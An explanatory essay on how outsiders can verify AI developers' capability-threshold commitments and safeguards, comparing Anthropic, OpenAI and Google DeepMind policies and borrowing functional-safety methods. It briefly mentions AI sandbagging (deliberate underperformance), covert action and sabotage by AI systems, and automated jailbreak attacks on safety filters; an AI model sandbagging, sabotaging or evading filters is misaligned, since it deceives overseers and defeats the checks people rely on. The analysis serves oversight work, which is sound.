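# Third-party verification of capability-triggered safeguards in AI developers' safety policies

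## What an outside check has to establish

A safety policy is a published document in which a developer of advanced AI models promises to have certain protections in place if one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That level is called a capability threshold. The protections are called required safeguards, and they include security around the files that hold the trained model (its weights), limits on who may use the model, and filters on what it will answer. Examples of safety policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve published policies, nine of which have capability thresholds.

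The same company writes the policy, tests the model, decides whether the model has reached the threshold (the threshold determination) and installs the safeguards. This makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the company has kept its promise, and they have to check several separate things to find out.

### Origin and conditional form

Anthropic published the earliest of these policies on 19 September 2023. It modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms, and promised to pause scaling its models whenever its precautions were inadequate for their abilities (Anthropic, 2023). It credited the framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR, which published its own account a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts of a good policy: limits on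 capability, protections, evaluation, a planned response if a model passes the limits, and accountability, which includes a way for others to verify that the developer is keeping its promises.

In October 2023 the UK government recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific mitigations at each. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more have joined since. Each company agreed to state the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's announcement, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

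The promise takes the form "if the model can do X, then safeguards Y" because nobody knows in advance when a model will be able to do X. Anthropic, in remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to reach supersonic speed. A fixed rule would either burden harmless models or arrive too late for dangerous ones. The conditional also suits people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect the safeguards soon, and someone who doubts they will ever come can expect the promise to require little beyond the tests. METR made the same case in 2023, but the case depends heavily on a condition METR attached, that the evaluations be accurate enough.

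Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which a model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights.

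In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes how the company now separates a modest set of safeguards that it will maintain whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company still promises at least its existing protections for any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds. An outsider therefore now has to establish which sentences of the policy bind the company before checking whether it has obeyed them.

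### The four claims inside "we comply"

A conditional promise fails in only one case, where the condition holds and the promised thing is missing. So a developer can keep its policy either by staying below the threshold or by having the safeguards ready, and a bare statement that it complies leaves open which. Anyone who means to rely on that statement is relying on up to four claims:

1. The threshold is well defined, so that informed people with the same evidence would agree whether a model had reached it.
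2. The model is on the side of the threshold where the developer places it.
3. The required safeguards are in place.
4. Those safeguards are good enough for the risk.

To check the definition, a verifier relies mostly on the policy, the account of how harm would come about, and the judgement of people who know the field. Anthropic's first policy contained both a sharp threshold and a vague one. A model crossed the autonomy threshold if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks overall, and the misuse threshold if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Two verifiers with the same test results would agree about autonomy but might well disagree about misuse. The autonomy threshold has its own weakness, since the listed tasks may be the wrong ones. The verifier also needs the right version of the policy, because the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling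 Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Nobody may run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it ends in the release of a weapon. Testers use proxy tests instead, most of them much easier than the real task. Failing an easy test of biological knowledge is a reason to think the model could not do the real task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it could. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor prompts or no tools, or pass because it memorised similar questions in training. The outsider therefore needs access to the model and an account of how hard the developer worked to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. Even with both, it will probably never be possible to rule out the ability completely, as the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes.

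Checking whether the safeguards are in place requires inspecting system settings and access logs, interviewing staff, and testing whether the filter runs on every route by which a customer can reach the model. Capability tests cannot settle this, and design documents are weak evidence for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that such documents show what a company intended to build but give limited insight into how the system performs under stress.

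Testing whether safeguards are sufficient requires attacking them. Outsiders try to get the forbidden advice out of the protected model or look for weaknesses in the security around the weights, and then someone has to infer the remaining risk from the results. A successful attack can quickly refute the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, but a failed one supports it only in proportion to the attackers' skill and time. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying. A developer can also install every safeguard on its own list and still fail this test because the list was too short.

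The four claims are not always equally important. In a review of two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In those cases, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An outsider can then leave open whether the model has passed that threshold and concentrate on checking the safeguards. But the same question arises at the next threshold up, where the safeguards are more burdensome and may not exist.

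### Verification, evaluation and audit

People use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what a reader may conclude from a check. The definitions here follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a model or a company's practice, whatever the company has claimed. An audit of the kind the paper proposes combines the two, uses non-public information, and ends in a reported conclusion.

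Suppose a developer announces that its model is below the biological threshold because it correctly answered 40 of 100 questions on laboratory virology, while specialists average 60.

To verify the score, an outsider gives the same model the same 100 questions, with the same prompts and marking scheme, and checks whether it scores near 40. The score will rarely be exactly 40, since these models vary from run to run. If it is close, the developer reported its result honestly.

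An outside evaluator sets the 40 aside and tests what the model can do. She gives it a search tool, spends two weeks improving the prompts, and adds tasks of her own, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment went wrong. Now the model beats the specialists. The verified score and her finding are both correct, but her finding puts the developer's determination in serious doubt.

An auditor would do both of these things and also examine the developer's internal records. These would help establish whether the developer left any tests out of the announcement, whether the model it tested is the one it sells, who signed the determination, and whether anyone on the safety team objected. The auditor would then report whether the determination is justified under the policy and how much confidence that conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe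 this confidence, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

The Frontier Model Forum uses a different set of categories: confirmation, in which an outsider examines the developer's own tests and reasoning; robustness, in which the outsider applies other methods; and supplementation, in which the developer uses outside expertise or staff for its internal work. Confirmation is close to verification, though it also covers whether a test measures what it should, and robustness is a kind of evaluation. Supplementation is useful, but it is not a check on the developer's claims. A statement that "external experts were involved" may mean only that the company hired, for example, a biologist to help write its tests.

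### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer can get a threshold determination wrong by failing to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, or by declaring a crossing that has not happened.

When a developer doesn't declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a dangerous model stays in use with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Most of the harm falls on people outside the company, above all the possible victims of an attack. They have no say in the decision and usually no way of knowing that anyone made it. The developer continues to sell the product and may face legal or reputational damage, but only later and only if someone traces the harm to the model.

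Wrongly declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold does immediate harm, mostly to the developer, through delayed release, expensive security and lost ground to competitors. It also harms customers. METR pointed out that the ability to help with biological weapons is likely to emerge alongside ability in medical research, so restrictions on a harmless model would hinder legitimate scientists. Frequent false alarms would also discredit the tests.

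A company that considers only its own interests will therefore lean towards not declaring. Anthropic has more or less acknowledged this incentive. Williams and Freund report that one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026 was that the old version discouraged it from declaring higher thresholds, since a declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". These statements should be read with some care, because they come from a company explaining why it loosened its commitments. Nor does an incentive to stay silent prove that anyone did, and Anthropic's precautionary use of stricter safeguards suggests that it did not. Still, companies rarely volunteer that their own rules tempted them to understate a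 risk, and the temptation is not peculiar to Anthropic.

A developer can lean toward the convenient answer without lying. Anthropic described a zone of doubt in which its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available by the end. With evidence like this, a team under pressure to ship can reach the convenient answer in good faith by stopping the elicitation a little early or by treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. An outside check has to look for such choices as well as for false statements.

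### Who does the checking, and on whose terms

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR design their own tests of dangerous abilities and run them on models that developers let them access. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release and can draw on government expertise in sensitive subjects such as weapons. Commercial auditors examine a company for a fee, as accountants do, which funds their growth but also gives them a reason to please the companies that pay them. Regulators can demand information that the others have to negotiate for, if the law gives them that power.

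The case for involving outside verifiers begins with the developers' conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on speed and market position while judging for themselves whether their products are too risky to release, and safety teams that are pressed to narrow their scope or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some of the relevant detail would help attackers and much of it takes an expert to interpret. There is some evidence that outside testing works, since the British and American institutes found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. That evidence concerns faults in particular models and does not establish that outsiders can overturn a determination the developer wants to keep. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry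 out such assessments.

The Frontier Model Forum is more reserved about outside assessments, which it says complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. It argues that internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders can, that qualified assessors are few, and that the lack of common standards for methods makes results hard to compare. These points are fair, and Brundage and colleagues also present auditing as an addition to internal safety work and regulation.

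The two differ over how much control the developer should have. In the Forum's report, the developer engages assessors at the times and depths it judges most likely to be informative, and gives them the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, widen the scope in response to what they find, and have deep access to internal records. The Forum's arrangement may work well enough for finding faults that a developer would want to know about. It is much weaker for detecting an undeclared threshold crossing, because the developer has a reason to stay silent and also decides what the assessors see.

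## Turning a safety policy into claims that can be checked

An auditor first has to sort the policy's sentences by kind. Some name a protection or a date, others state an aim, and others promise only that the company will make a good argument later. Each kind needs different evidence, and some can never turn out false. The auditor then has the harder job of rewriting the sentences that define capability thresholds so that a test result could count against them.

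### Three policies and their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets four capability thresholds. Two of them, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in other documents, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps several hundred, to design and deploy a novel weapon that might do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

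Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The last covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the company's 2025 version covered.

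The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model is High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and must have suitable security while developing one. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI also named areas where it was still developing threat models and tests, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It removed persuasion from the framework.

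An auditor must also know about an exception in the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it judged to pose critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios then reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that a revision was coming, so an auditor should confirm which version was in force on the day of any determination.

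Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The right-hand column below is based on version 3.0 of the framework, as reproduced by METR.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
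|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tracked | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Lowest biological threshold | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating a known threat | "Uplift" to low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
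| What it sets off | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security at least as strong as today's | Safeguards before release and security during development; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security for the weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds | The company itself |

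The biological thresholds measure a model's help against different baselines, though they sound alike. OpenAI compares it with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI and counts the additional expected harm, so the result depends on how likely an attack is as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic gives no baseline for CB-1, and for CB-2 it suggests, in a footnote, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that just matched those would add nothing by that measure but might add a good deal by OpenAI's. The thresholds also differ in what a novice must be able to do with the model's help. OpenAI's requires only creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also requires deploying it, which is a separate and difficult task.

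Even one company's documents can define the same threshold differently. In May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2 in its policy to fit the threat more closely. But the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October, still used a description from February. The roadmap requires only that the model "significantly help" a team, but the potential harm must be far greater than that of COVID-19. Under the policy, the model must replace a scarce expert, but harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore cross the threshold in one document and not the other. The policy presumably takes precedence, so an auditor who worked from the roadmap would test for the wrong thing.

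The table simplifies who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors would create anyway. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

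### What Anthropic's rewrite leaves to check

Anthropic's policy used to contain a rule that an outsider could apply almost mechanically. The 2025 version allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that the existing protections sufficed. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to install the "ASL-3" safeguards and test the model again to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, was a defined standard of security and deployment controls. The company's original promise to pause backed this rule.

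Exact rules make failures easy to see, because people can recognize a missed deadline without agreeing on what "catastrophic" means. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. To check the deadline independently, an outsider would have needed the evaluation dates, which only the company had.

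Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plan from its recommendation to the whole industry. At CB-1 the two are close. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the recommended standard, which is to have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. At CB-2 the recommendation is stricter than the plan. Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as those at CB-1 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on them. The recommendation is for protections that would hold against well-funded attackers, which probably means much stronger security, roughly level 4 on a scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. If an auditor found weaker security than that at CB-2, it would be a gap in the defences but not a breach of the policy.

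Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found a fixed list of controls for future capability levels too rigid, and prefers to specify the argument a developer must make and which attackers that argument must cover.

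An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. To check whether Anthropic kept the promise, an auditor would need to know what the company believed about its competitors and when, which means reading internal assessments and perhaps interviewing the people who wrote them.

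Other parts of the new policy are easier to test. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. If the company has kept the old filters working, an auditor can run the same attacks against the old and new ones and compare how many succeed.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so an auditor must find out when staff first had the evidence as well as when somebody signed the determination. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, which checks only whether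 it followed its main procedures.

The roadmap consists mostly of dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to find them. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. An automated system had attacked three generations of the company's biological filters with the same eight questions that the human participants had faced. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 pairings of filter and question, and equalled it in the other. An auditor could rerun the comparison from the logs, and would want to know who scored the attacks and whether the eight questions are representative of dangerous ones.

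The older goals are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their earlier wordings, so a reader can compare each promise with the result. One project was to prototype the company's main work under extreme security, including physical controls. Anthropic listed it as completed but explained that it had not focused on the physical controls. That is defensible, because the goal due in September was only an inventory of components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. However, the word "completed" would mislead anyone who remembered only the project's description. Another goal included regularly checking a sample of training data against the document that describes how the company's models should behave. Anthropic ran the checks, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, stopped running them routinely, and retired the goal. Neither case breaches the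 policy, but an auditor can report what changed and whether the explanation is sound.

An auditor must still assess the quality of the company's arguments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. This helps an auditor a good deal, since she can accept six claims and dispute two. But when a claim uses a likelihood such as "somewhat unlikely", two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

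Critics object most strongly to this part of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi read the change as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because the company promises a good argument but "They decide what is a good argument." The objection is right about most release decisions. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, but that freedom gives an auditor nothing to enforce. The objection is less fair to the rest of the policy, because an outsider could still demonstrate some failures in the minimum protections and reporting duties.

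### When a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing

A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold may apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI's recent history in cybersecurity shows how such a precautionary decision works.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which it did as a precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this conclusion on evaluations from the past few days and expert assessments. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags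 possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September, about seven months after its first High launch, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026), and two days later it began a limited release.

"Cannot rule out" is a claim about the evidence, so OpenAI had only to show that its tests left room for doubt. To support "below Critical", it would have had to show that skilled people with good tools had tried hard to draw out that level of ability and failed. An auditor can therefore accept the precautionary statement with far less access to the model.

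The auditor would also need to know when the ability first appeared, because OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development once a model is Critical. An evaluation shows only what the model could do on the day of the test, so she would ask for test results from earlier saved versions of Astra. She would also ask for details of the security around its weights in the weeks before 7 August. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so she has no higher threshold to check.

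The 2025 framework gave an auditor few specifics to check safeguards against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities or stated how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Without a list of required controls, an auditor of Astra has to judge whether the protections OpenAI chose "sufficiently minimize" the risk. She should also compare them with the safeguards OpenAI would have applied if the model had definitely crossed the threshold, because a precaution demands little of a company if it brings only lighter safeguards.

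In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. An auditor should record such a case as a denial that the threshold was crossed, because the company did not accept the other duties that crossing it would have triggered.

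### How twelve policies compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the more detailed policies. In December 2025, METR compared them with nine others by looking for common elements in the texts and quoting the relevant passages. All twelve companies describe limits on deployment, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven describe security for model weights. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

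That last count matters most to anyone checking a threshold. Two companies, Magic and xAI, have capability thresholds but no such commitment, and METR also singles them out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A model can score below any numerical threshold if it is tested carelessly, so an auditor of either company would have to judge how thoroughly it tested its models without a stated commitment to compare against.

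METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The paper publishes each of the 780 scores with quotations from the policy, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

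The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

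Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe serious steps like pausing development. An auditor can exclude such sentences from the check, because any conduct would satisfy them. Several companies measure their own risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

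According to the study, its scoring involves judgement, its criteria mostly reward the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and a company's practice may differ from its written policy. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that one of its authors, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The most relevant finding here is that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. This does not depend on the exact scores, and anyone can confirm it by trying to apply a sentence that defines a threshold.

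### One threshold sentence, rewritten

In the wording that METR reproduces, a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This threshold is better than many because it names a group of people and a baseline, but an auditor would still have to settle at least six things to apply it.

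| Words in the threshold | What they leave open | A testable version | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can" | Which version, with which tools, after how much effort? | The strongest version, with filters and refusals removed, using web search and laboratory software, after an agreed amount of elicitation | Proof that the tested model is the one on sale; elicitation logs |
| "Meaningful" | How big a difference? | A success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than without the model | A controlled trial large enough to measure that difference |
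| "Counterfactual", with 2021 tools | What may the comparison group use? | Textbooks, papers and web search, with no AI-generated answers | Records of what each participant could open |
| "Novice" | How basic is basic? | Life-science graduates who have never worked with dangerous pathogens | Recruitment and screening records |
| "Enables them to create" | The whole job or one step of it? | Completing a harmless stand-in for every difficult step within six months | Laboratory results, marked by specialists who do not know who used the model |
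| "Known threats" | Which ones? | A confidential list agreed with government specialists | The list, its date, and the reasons for omissions |

The figures are only illustrations. The 10% and the six months resemble those in the Carnegie Endowment's example, but the 10% there was a malicious person's chance of success rather than an increase in that chance.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether the threshold uses the relative or absolute increase in success rate. Suppose 1% of novices succeed without the model and 3% succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate but added only two percentage points, well short of a ten-point threshold. For a very destructive weapon, the relative increase may be the better guide, because a small absolute increase across many would-be attackers could still mean an extra catastrophe.

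Suppose instead that the rate rises from 10% to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that rise. A smaller trial might well find no clear difference, but that would not establish that the model is below High. To show that, the developer must show that the whole range of plausible values for the increase lies below ten percentage points. In a small trial, the range might run from a slight fall to a rise of twenty points, so the developer could not rule out that the model had reached High.

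The auditor and the developer should agree on the wording and the numbers before anyone sees results, and record who chose them. Otherwise the developer can pick whichever reading its model passes. The auditor should not choose the numbers alone, because how much extra risk counts as "meaningful" depends on what society should accept, and technical skill does not qualify anyone to decide that.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping preset evaluations in October 2024 are a reasonable argument against making the claims this precise. It said that such evaluations might miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. A model could pass every test in the table and still be dangerous, for instance by guiding novices through a method that the stand-in tasks left out. The rewritten claims should therefore supplement the policy's original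 sentence, and the auditor should ask specialists at the end whether a model that passed the tests still fits that sentence.

The safeguards also need to be stated as claims that can be checked. Stelling and colleagues recommend tying each measurable sign of risk to a measurable standard for the protections, which the developer must meet once a model reaches that level of risk. For OpenAI's threshold, the claim might be that ten skilled attackers, each with 100 hours and access like an ordinary customer's, fail to extract usable help on any of the difficult steps. A test result could then contradict the claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though someone would still have to justify the choice of ten attackers and 100 hours.

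## How functional-safety standards set requirements by severity of hazard

For decades, engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have had to justify figures like those ten attackers and 100 hours. They must decide how reliable a protection has to be, often before the accident it guards against has ever happened, and then convince someone outside the project that it is that reliable. Their field, functional safety, covers protections that detect a dangerous situation and act on it, for instance by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. It excludes protections such as blast walls, which save lives without detecting or acting on anything.

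The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a body that writes standards for electrical equipment, first published in 1998. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), traces the standard to doubts about computers. Before the 1980s, shutdown systems used relays for their logic, and engineers could follow what the relays did. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers questioned whether they were fit for safety, because a software fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it, and because software was easier to change than wiring. IEC 61508 set conditions for using programmable controllers in safety systems. Its second edition, from 2010, is still current. Railways, process plants, carmakers and others have their own standards, many of which derive from IEC 61508.

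### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The method works back from an accident to a requirement. For example, the outlet valve on a tank that separates gas from liquid can jam shut, so that pressure builds until the tank bursts.

The engineers first draw a boundary around the equipment they want to protect and look for hazards inside it. They leave safety systems out at this stage, since they do not yet know which ones they need. The search is commonly a workshop where specialists go through the plant section by section, combining a property of the process, such as pressure or flow, with a guide word such as "more", "none" or "reverse". The combination "more pressure" leads them to the jammed valve.

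They then estimate the risk without the protection, which is how often the dangerous event would happen and how much harm it would do. Suppose the valve jams 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and an unprotected jam would kill several people.

Next, someone has to decide how often such an accident is tolerable. According to Lundteigen, offshore oil and gas companies often set the limit for losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at once in 10,000 years. They typically set a limit ten times stricter for any single event that could cause the loss. Any such limit implies that some deaths are acceptable if they are rare enough, so it can't be calculated. For the tank, suppose the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years.

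The unprotected risk is 2,000 times too high. The engineers assign this gap to a safety function, which here consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that shuts off the inlet. An accident now requires both a jam and a failure of the function:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

The function may therefore fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, or one in 2,000. The engineers look up this figure in the standard's tables to find the safety integrity level (SIL).

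| Level | Allowed probability of failure per demand | Allowed dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank needs a SIL 3 function. Its requirement comes from the per-demand column, which applies to functions that the plant needs less than once a year on average. The per-hour column applies to functions that work more often or continuously, as in railway signalling. The two columns are consistent if a year is rounded to 10,000 hours, as Carrone (2016) does in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in 1,000 allows one accident in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

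A SIL applies to a single safety function. One controller may run both a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function, and a plant as a whole has no SIL. An AI capability level, by contrast, applies to a whole model.

Engineers can also divide the gap between several protections. If the tank has a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 20 demands, the electronic function is allowed to fail once in 100, because 1/20 × 1/100 = 1/2,000. The requirement on the electronics falls from SIL 3 to SIL 2. (One in 100 is on the border with SIL 1, and Lundteigen advises taking the stricter level.) The multiplication holds only if the two protections fail independently. If the same dirt in the gas could block both the sensor and the relief valve, the true risk might be many times higher than calculated.

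Most accidents have several possible causes, so engineers list the causes, multiply the frequency of each by the failure probabilities of the protections against it, and add up the results. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the existing protections would allow an explosion once in 833 years, against a tolerable limit of once in 10,000. Adding a function that fails once in 20 demands brings this to once in 16,667 years, so SIL 1 is enough. Engineers may credit the plant's ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction, on the grounds that nobody can argue it is more reliable than the weakest function the standard recognises. This limit is useful because the people who run a plant tend to trust the system they see working every day.

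If the calculation calls for fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands, engineers generally assume that no one can build such a function, so they redesign the plant instead. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, although railway signalling depends on it.

### When nobody knows the frequencies

The calculation needs frequencies that people often don't have. For such cases, Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes the risk graph, a branching diagram. A team chooses a class for the consequence, from minor injury to very many deaths, then for how often people are in the danger area, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event would be without the protection. The branch they end on gives a SIL, or shows that no special requirement applies or that a single electronic safety function would not be enough.

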